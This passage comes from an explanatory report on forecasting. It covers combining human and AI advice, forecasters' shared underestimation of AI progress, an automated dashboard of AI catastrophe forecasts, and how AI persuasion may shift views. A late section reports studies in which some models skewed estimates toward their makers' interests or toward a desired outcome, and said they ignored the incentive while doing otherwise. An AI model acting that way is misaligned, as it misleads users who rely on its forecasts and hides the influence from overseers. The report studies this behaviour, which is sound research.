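Advisers influenced people much more when they all agreed than when they were split. On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it 60% of the time when two of three advisers wrongly disagreed with them, but only 21% of the time when all three did. Unanimous advice also made people more willing to correct their own mistakes, so it was often useful. But people could not tell from the votes whether unanimous advisers were right.

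People can still give some weight to their own judgment when they have more advisers. In the city-manager game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave a single AI recommendation an estimated 55% or 65% of the weight, depending on which AI it came from. When they saw both recommendations, they gave the two a combined weight of 65% and their own first forecasts the remaining 35%.

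### A procedure for a forecasting team

A team can keep the benefits of both procedures by recording two forecasts from each person, one before seeing any AI output and one after. In the example below, a team of five forecasts whether the central bank will cut rates in March.

| Step | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each member writes down a forecast without using AI | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70; median 0.50 | People: separate judgments worked well in Berger and colleagues' comparison, but for yes/no answers |
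| 2. A coordinator asks three different AI models and treats their median as one forecast | 0.70, 0.72 and 0.80; median 0.72 | Models only: Aitchison and colleagues' combinations |
| 3. The coordinator averages the two medians, with weights fixed in advance | 0.61 with equal weights | People: Yáñez and colleagues' teams, for choices between two results. Models only: simple averages of probabilities |
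| 4. Members read one another's reasons and the AI's, and check the facts | They find a recent speech by the bank's governor | People: discussion in the Good Judgment Project. Models only: exchanging reasons between AIs |
| 5. Each member writes down a second forecast | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72; median 0.65 | People: advice can improve individuals, but these studies did not test whether forecasting first helps |
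| 6. After the outcome, the team scores the AI, both human medians and the average | The team adjusts its weights after many questions | Arithmetic: not tested as a routine |

Asking people to forecast before they see the AI's advice may make them too reluctant to revise. In Berger and colleagues' data, people clung to their first answers even when the AI was right, and writing a forecast down may strengthen that tendency. Tsuchiya and Baba asked everyone to answer before seeing the advice, so their experiment cannot show whether that order is better. The first forecasts are still worth having, because without them the team cannot measure how much the AI changed its members' forecasts or recover what they thought independently. Members also have to make those forecasts without consulting AI. As Spiro points out, people consult AI privately, so a coordinator cannot see whether a supposedly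 independent forecast came from a chatbot.

The team should not average the AI's forecast with the second set of human forecasts as if the two were independent. The members' median has already moved from 0.50 to 0.65, about 68% of the way to the AI's 0.72. Averaging 0.65 with 0.72 would give 0.685, 84% of the way, so the AI would have most of the weight while the coordinator thought it had half.

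That leaves the team with two candidate forecasts, the average of 0.61 from step 3 and the second median of 0.65. If members revised their forecasts because they had found the governor's speech, the second median reflects information that the average lacks and is probably the better forecast. If they revised them only because the AI was more confident than they were, the average gives the AI a weight that the team chose. The team should settle on a rule before it sees either number, or it may pick the one it likes.

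## Forecasters' shared errors about AI progress

Changing the order of advice or the weights cannot correct a mistake that the people and the AI all make. Human forecasters seem to have made such a mistake about AI itself, since most have expected slower progress than has occurred. Measuring whether AI help improves forecasts about AI therefore requires knowing how accurate people were without it.

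### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The two groups also exchanged arguments. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

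The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that they also scored participants on how accurately they predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers. Participants gave their own estimates separately, so they could predict the others' answers without moving their own towards them. The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

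*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. At the end, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most of them had kept their views.

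Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants gave more practical reasons. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey found no way to make them look more closely. Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled anonymous teammates and waits of more than a week for replies. One thought GPT-4 would have made it faster to read up on an unfamiliar field.

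### What the first 38 outcomes showed

By mid-2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a count that presumably treats each date as a separate question. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
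| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. For good forecasters, the results should have landed in the upper half of their expected range about as often as in the lower half, so the probabilities they gave in this table should have averaged near 50%. Both groups' averages were well below that, and the superforecasters' average was lower.

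Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may reflect enthusiasm for their own field as much as knowledge of it.

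The median forecasts were generally about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, but they did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

### Forecasts made since then

Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

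Forecasters did better in a later survey, in which 421 people gave the newsletter AI Digest their forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed those forecasts. OpenAI released results for a new model, o3, while the survey was open, and the starting scores below include those results.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
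|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
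| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They judged their uncertainty fairly well. Many gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and on average across the seven measures, about 77% of these ranges contained it, though only 58% did for revenue.

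The survey respondents were not a typical crowd. Half of them expected AI to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half was no more accurate on the benchmarks than the rest, but nearly everyone in the survey followed AI closely enough to read a newsletter about it.

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did worse on the same mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, although they forecast later. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the panel, which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

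Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' expectations of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

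Superforecasters have not always predicted the slowest AI progress. Good Judgment quotes a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute says AI had probably caught up by July 2026, so even 2028 now looks late.

### A 5% chance that came true

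In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve another that year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. By December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

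Earlier forecasts were no better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between AI answering difficult questions with known answers and AI having new ideas.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had inside knowledge and was more optimistic. At the beginning of 2025, he said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which press reports suggested was Navier–Stokes. His timing was nearly right, although a rival company found a solution first. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the institute's panel, gave Hassabis's remark more weight than anything else and put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%. The median was about 20% for both the panel's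 experts and its superforecasters. Mayland wondered whether some members had never seen the remark.

But the panel's question required the Clay Institute to accept the solution, which it does only at least two years after publication, and which took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, which will almost certainly prove a good forecast of the question as worded, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. When isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users a differently worded question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, the crowd forecast was at one point 38%, but that question mostly depends on whether AI solves the next problem before people do.

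Alexander does not give the wording of the question behind the 5% forecast. If the question required only a solution, the forecast was a large miss, with a Brier score of 0.90. If it required the official prize, 5% was too high. Alexander clearly reads the forecast as a miss. Even so, one event forecast at 5% proves little, because a calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to 20 events should expect one of them to happen.

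### Why averaging did not help

Combining the FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 largely cancelled out their errors. Forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, but the overall median was almost exactly right.

In the 2022 tournament, both groups erred in the same direction on AI. Weighting the superforecasters' and experts' probabilities equally would have given an average of about 17% for the four results in the table, still far below 50%. The groups had different backgrounds and argued for months without converging on AI risk, but these differences did not prevent a shared error about AI progress.

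The errors in the revenue forecasts also had a more specific shared cause, because the forecasters all started from the same out-of-date number, like Ana, Ben and Chloe with their old inflation report. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue rate as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that figure was several months old, and Epoch estimates that the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The old number explains only part of the error, since many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

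Forecasters may also have shared some habits of reasoning. McCluskey noticed the superforecasters treating claims about new technology as hype, which is often sensible. Todd identifies two more habits in his own forecasts. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated steady proportional growth. If a score doubles every year, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that 10% will become 20%, but many people would expect 12%.

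AI assistants cannot have caused the errors in the contests that began in 2021 or in the 2022 tournament, because hardly anyone had one then. Panel members in 2025 and forecasters in 2026 could easily have used one, so AI may have contributed to the later errors, though people had already made the same mistake without it.

### Do AI forecasters inherit the error?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including years of sceptical articles about AI, so they could repeat human errors about AI progress. Alexander says that AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have underestimated AI progress every year. The shared 5% forecast for the Millennium Prize fits that pattern.

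This is evidence that AI forecasters make the same error, but not that they learned it from people. Their picture of AI may be out of date, because their training data ends months before they forecast and AI changes quickly. Some may copy published human forecasts. It's also possible that people and AI both weighed the available evidence reasonably and were surprised. Or models may inherit a method rather than an opinion. Developers often tell them to start from base rates, as Schoenegger and colleagues told their good assistant, and past base rates can mislead when progress speeds up.

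Spiro found that models resemble the crowd as it was before ChatGPT, which supports the general idea that models inherit forecasters' errors. But on technology questions, those models predicted "yes" too often, which is the opposite of underestimating progress. AI assistants are therefore not always too cautious about technology.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking the same model about AI progress with and without recent news, and with and without access to human forecasts. If its errors shrank when it had the news, outdated information would be the likely cause. If they shrank without access to human forecasts, the model had probably been copying those forecasts. Errors that remained in both cases might come from its training, its method, or surprises that nobody could have foreseen.

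### How many surprises were there really?

The four AI results in the tournament were not independent, since faster AI progress made every one of them more likely. Treating them as independent makes the forecasts look worse than they were. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities give about 1 in 500. If all four instead depended entirely on the pace of progress, any pace fast enough for the least likely result, the olympiad result, would also have produced the other three. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the olympiad result alone, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The chance implied by each group's forecasts lies between its two figures.

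Later surprises add less evidence than they seem to, for the same reason. High benchmark scores, high revenue and a solved Millennium Prize problem may all result from one acceleration that forecasters missed. Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament also overlap, since both included the MATH benchmark.

The choice of questions matters too. A question about when something will happen can be settled early only if the event happens early. The olympiad question was of this kind, and the 2025 scoring could include it only because AI had won gold sooner than most people expected. Questions about slower developments are still open. The three benchmark questions are better evidence because they had fixed dates.

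Someone who picked different forecasts could reach the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that collects prominent public predictions, had settled five of them by September 2026. Four had failed because AI progressed more slowly than predicted, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete and another that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct prediction was of an olympiad gold medal in 2025, the result that superforecasters had thought least likely. This record is compatible with Todd's more favourable view of company leaders, because he treats a prediction that comes true a year late as a near miss, whereas it counts as a failure on the website.

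Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. People who followed AI closely expected the public to be much more concerned about technology than it was. Forecasters therefore fairly consistently underestimated what AI can do and how much its makers earn, but not its effects in general.

### From benchmarks to risk

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI benchmarks and more worried about AI catastrophe, but their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that their worry was better founded. In a related test, the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

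This is weak evidence that forecasting skill and risk estimates are unrelated. Most of the 38 questions probably had little to do with AI, and luck strongly affects scores on so few questions. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variance in scores, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15, which would be hard to detect among 169 people. Still, the tournament doesn't show that more accurate forecasters were either more or less worried.

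Astral Codex Ten quotes the institute's finding that the two groups hardly differed in their forecasts of three AI benchmarks for 2030, so their disagreement seems to have been partly about something that benchmarks do not measure. To expect a catastrophe, someone must also believe that advanced AI would work against people and that people would fail to stop it. When superforecasters were asked to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, but only to 1%. A superforecaster could therefore accept having greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress and still consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

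In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch thinks many respondents had underestimated how much AI could help people without expert training. However, the rating is based on what a model could help someone do, so a high rating doesn't mean anyone has used the model to cause harm.

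The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would be a worse miss for the superforecasters, but it would still concern AI progress, not whether AI is dangerous.

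## Do AI tools improve collective judgment about the risks of AI?

The tournament's questions about catastrophe will stay open for decades, but governments and AI companies have to decide now how much risk to accept. AI tools might help them judge that risk better, or might spread one unreliable estimate to everyone who asks. No experiment appears to have measured whether AI help makes a group's forecasts of AI risk more accurate or more alike. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from AI models' own forecasts and from experiments on how talking to an AI changes people's views on other subjects.

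### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, with no more than one from each family. When AIRO launched in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

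The Forecasting Research Institute runs the forecasts every week, according to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline forecast is the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

The table compares the first forecasts with those of human experts from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), who answered similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

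| Event | AIRO's median | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Opus 5 gave the lowest probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 (1.5%), and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest (7.5%). The median was 6%, so the other two models must each have given between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was far below all the others, including Anthropic's other model. The mean of the four forecasts was 5.25%.

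### Why the models gave higher risks than the experts

The AI models put the risk by 2050 at three times the experts' figure, so they do not simply play down the dangers of AI. But the higher figure does not show that the models are right. Part of the gap may exist because the models answered three months later, with newer information, and because the questions differed slightly. The panel counted only catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period.

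The size of the gap depends on the choice of experts. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, almost the same as AIRO's 12.3%. The models may have produced their estimate independently or drawn on text that reported the experts' figure.

The models' greater pessimism seems to be almost entirely about AI. Subtracting the AI risk from the total risk by 2050 leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts, though subtracting one median from another gives only a rough figure.

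They also disagree about when the danger is greatest. The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply an average yearly risk for each period between those dates.

| Period | AIRO's implied yearly risk | Experts' implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2030 | 0.11% | 0.07% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% |

The models' figures imply a dangerous period between 2031 and 2050, after which the yearly risk halves, while the experts' imply a fairly steady risk. A discussion between people who hold these two views would be more productive if it started with what they expect to happen in the 2030s rather than with totals for the century.

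### What automated forecasts can add

AIRO can respond to news much faster than a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The panel's risk forecasts could not reflect the suspension, but weekly forecasts could have done so within days.

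Speed helps only if the weekly changes reflect the news. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models, five times each, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The reliability figures imply that a typical model's repeated answers had a standard deviation of roughly four percentage points, although nothing had changed between runs. AIRO's models may be steadier, because they are more capable and do research first. If they aren't, a weekly change of a point or two in the 2050 forecast could easily be noise.

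AI models also don't get tired, so they can answer far more questions than a human panel. AIRO covers time horizons from six months to 2100 and harms including epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents caused by AI systems that act against their users' wishes. It also covers different levels of severity, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

Many linked forecasts could help people find out why they disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

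Judging one such question takes several estimates. Suppose Ben gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and considers a warning event that he thinks is 10% likely. He would raise his forecast to 38% if the event happened and lower it to 18% if it did not. His expected change is therefore 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.6 percentage points. Everyone in the group has to make these estimates for every candidate question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts build networks of such questions about AI risk. An AI forecaster could draft and test far more of them, which may be a better use of its speed than producing another overall estimate of the risk.

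The models' explanations are useful too, because anyone can check the sources. Readers can discount a forecast that relies on an out-of-date report, as Ben could have done with his inflation report. But an explanation may leave out something that influenced the forecast.

As a referee between experts who disagree, AIRO is weaker than its four models suggest, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

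### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI advances

AIRO also has each model forecast how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. In September, the median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed a score that, by its own forecast, had a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

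The increase is small because the assumption is only mildly surprising. But if the models are underestimating AI progress again, as they have before, then by their own reasoning their headline forecasts of risk are too low.

The expert panel considered scenarios that differed much more. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

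| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before 10% of the population died.

A conditional forecast is most useful when people can check whether its condition has been met. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which a government can run and respond to.

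AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy, because it may reflect a correlation rather than a cause. Alexander gives the example of a recession that makes voters turn to the Democrats. The economy would then be worse after Democratic victories, even if the party did nothing to harm it.

The same problem can arise in the preliminary forecasts for different policy scenarios in AIRO's accompanying white paper. Suppose a government is more likely to restrict AI after a dangerous model appears, and a restriction always halves the risk of catastrophe.

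| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance of a restriction | Risk with a restriction | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model appears | 20% | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| No dangerous model appears | 80% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The risk of catastrophe is 0.68% with a restriction and 0.2% without one. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who compared them directly would wrongly conclude that restrictions more than triple the risk. A forecaster avoids this mistake by comparing the two policies twice, once for cases with a dangerous model and once for cases without.

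Real decisions involve many such circumstances. Alexander notes that ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which would be an absurd amount of work for people but a modest amount for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works.

### Rare disasters provide almost no feedback

Forecasters normally learn which methods work by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but this is hardly possible for forecasts of catastrophe. The experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and the models gave 6%. If none happens, the result after 24 years will favour the experts by a factor of only 1.04 (98% against 94%). If one does happen, the result will favour the models by a factor of three, but it will come too late to help.

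The institute's case for trusting AIRO rests partly on AI models having matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its questions resolve soon and usually have relevant precedents. *Normal Tech*'s *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI has no relevant precedent, because past technological revolutions and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This objection applies to both human and AI forecasters, and more computing power does not overcome it. It is strongest against precise totals such as 12.3%. Judging that one policy is safer than another may require less precision, but it still requires some evidence.

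Forecasters have more opportunities to learn from smaller disasters. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, which implies a roughly one in three chance of such an event by that year. AIRO's forecasts of less severe incidents should also resolve sooner than its forecasts of catastrophe.

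A good record on these questions would be encouraging, but it would not show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of a disaster millions of times larger. The causes may also differ. Panel members most often expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. In Kauk's study, 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of extinction or disempowerment.

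Forecasts of "catastrophe" can also differ in how they define the word. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if society continued as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The panel's forecast of 0.3% by 2030 used a much higher threshold, the deaths of 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people.

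### When models and experts read one another

Kauk asked AI models a question about AI risk that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in an earlier survey. The models' answers differed little from one another.

| Measure | 241 AI models | 1,321 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

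The models' answers were above the researchers' median but below their mean, so whether the models were higher or lower than the researchers depends on the measure. Averaging each model's five answers made the models look slightly more alike, but it cannot explain a fivefold difference in spread.

The models had no web access, yet 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might mean that more capable models assess the danger more accurately, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and the estimates can't be checked.

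If each researcher asked an assistant that answered 10%, and moved their own estimate halfway towards that figure, the median would rise from 5% to 7.5%. The standard deviation would halve to 11.5 points, and the middle 90% of estimates would run from 5% to 40%. The researchers would appear to agree much more, even though they had learned nothing new about AI. Nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate, individually or as a crowd.

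Experts and models can also influence each other. Suppose experts start with an estimate of 2% and models with 6%, and each month both move a quarter of the way towards the other's latest figure. Their estimates will be 3% and 5% after one month, and 3.75% and 4.25% after three. The estimates converge towards 4% without any new evidence, but an observer might mistake their agreement for two separate lines of evidence.

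AIRO's models can find the institute's own expert forecasts online, and the experts can read AIRO. The models' first forecasts were well above the panel's, so the models had not simply copied them. The models could still have drawn on other published figures, such as the 25% chance of disaster given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The institute could test for this by withholding published risk estimates from the models, and it could collect the panel's forecasts before showing members AIRO's.

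This matters particularly for AI safety because people in the field are unusually willing to use forecasts. Alexander points out that an AI forecaster good at predicting AI could quickly affect policy work and grant decisions. Its mistakes could spread through that work just as quickly.

### Do AI models favour AI or their makers?

Researchers have found signs that models change their forecasts according to whose interests are at stake, even when the evidence stays the same, though not in forecasts of catastrophe. This problem differs from an ordinary error, such as repeating an outdated survey, which better information can correct.

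In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, with the user mentioning a possible investment in one AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Some models may have treated the question as partly about the named company, which would make its name relevant. But the results were similar when the user asked whether any company would reach artificial general intelligence with language models, where that explanation does not apply.

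Claude's responses to the bubble question often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. In the other question, its reasoning mostly didn't disclose the bias. Readers therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal such influences. Betley and colleagues couldn't tell whether any single answer was biased, so they had to compare many answers to questions that differed in one detail.

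They found larger effects in a more artificial test. They asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a good cause would receive money if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. An unbiased model's estimates would fall on that side half the time. Those of the most biased models, which included two versions of Claude Opus, did so about 90% of the time. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet while revising their estimates until the numbers crossed the threshold.

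An AI forecaster might also skew a risk estimate if it expected one answer to do more good. It could exaggerate the danger as easily as play it down. No study has shown either, and Betley and colleagues stress that many of the biases they found were small. Researchers could test for this skew by asking the same question about catastrophe several times, changing only what the user planned to do with the answer.

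Other studies have found bias in favour of AI companies or AI itself. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models on 206 negative news stories and found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models did. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing a job title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10% when the other details stayed the same. This bias does not necessarily lower forecasts of risk, because a model that overrates the importance of AI might overestimate its dangers as well as its benefits.

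Bias toward the company that made them cannot explain most of the range among AIRO's forecasts for 2050. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both come from Anthropic, yet Fable's forecast was at least three times Opus's. But comparing the four models would not reveal a bias they all share. Adding models from other companies would help somewhat, although those companies also have a stake in how people see AI.

### Can talking to an AI change people's views of AI risk?

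At least one chatbot exists to persuade people that AI threatens humanity. Samin (2025), in *We automatically change people’s minds on the AI threat*, reports that 24 users rated its replies on a scale that ended at "Completely changed my mind". The median was 5 and the average 4.46, apparently out of 10. In *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin acknowledges that people who leave ratings may not be typical users. Some gave a zero because they already agreed. Nobody recorded users' estimates of the risk before and after they used the chatbot, so the ratings do not show how much their views changed.

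People can change their estimates of AI risk quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. No AI assistant was involved, there was no comparison group, and the audience was already unusually worried. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, forecasters who had studied the subject hardly changed their estimates after months of argument. A conversation with an AI may well affect a newcomer far more than a superforecaster.

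Controlled experiments on other subjects suggest that an AI would be persuasive about AI risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested typed conversations, most of them about British policy. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that this depended on the AI using facts. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Researchers know which direction is towards the truth for conspiracy theories, but they don't know whether a 6% estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2050 should be higher or lower.

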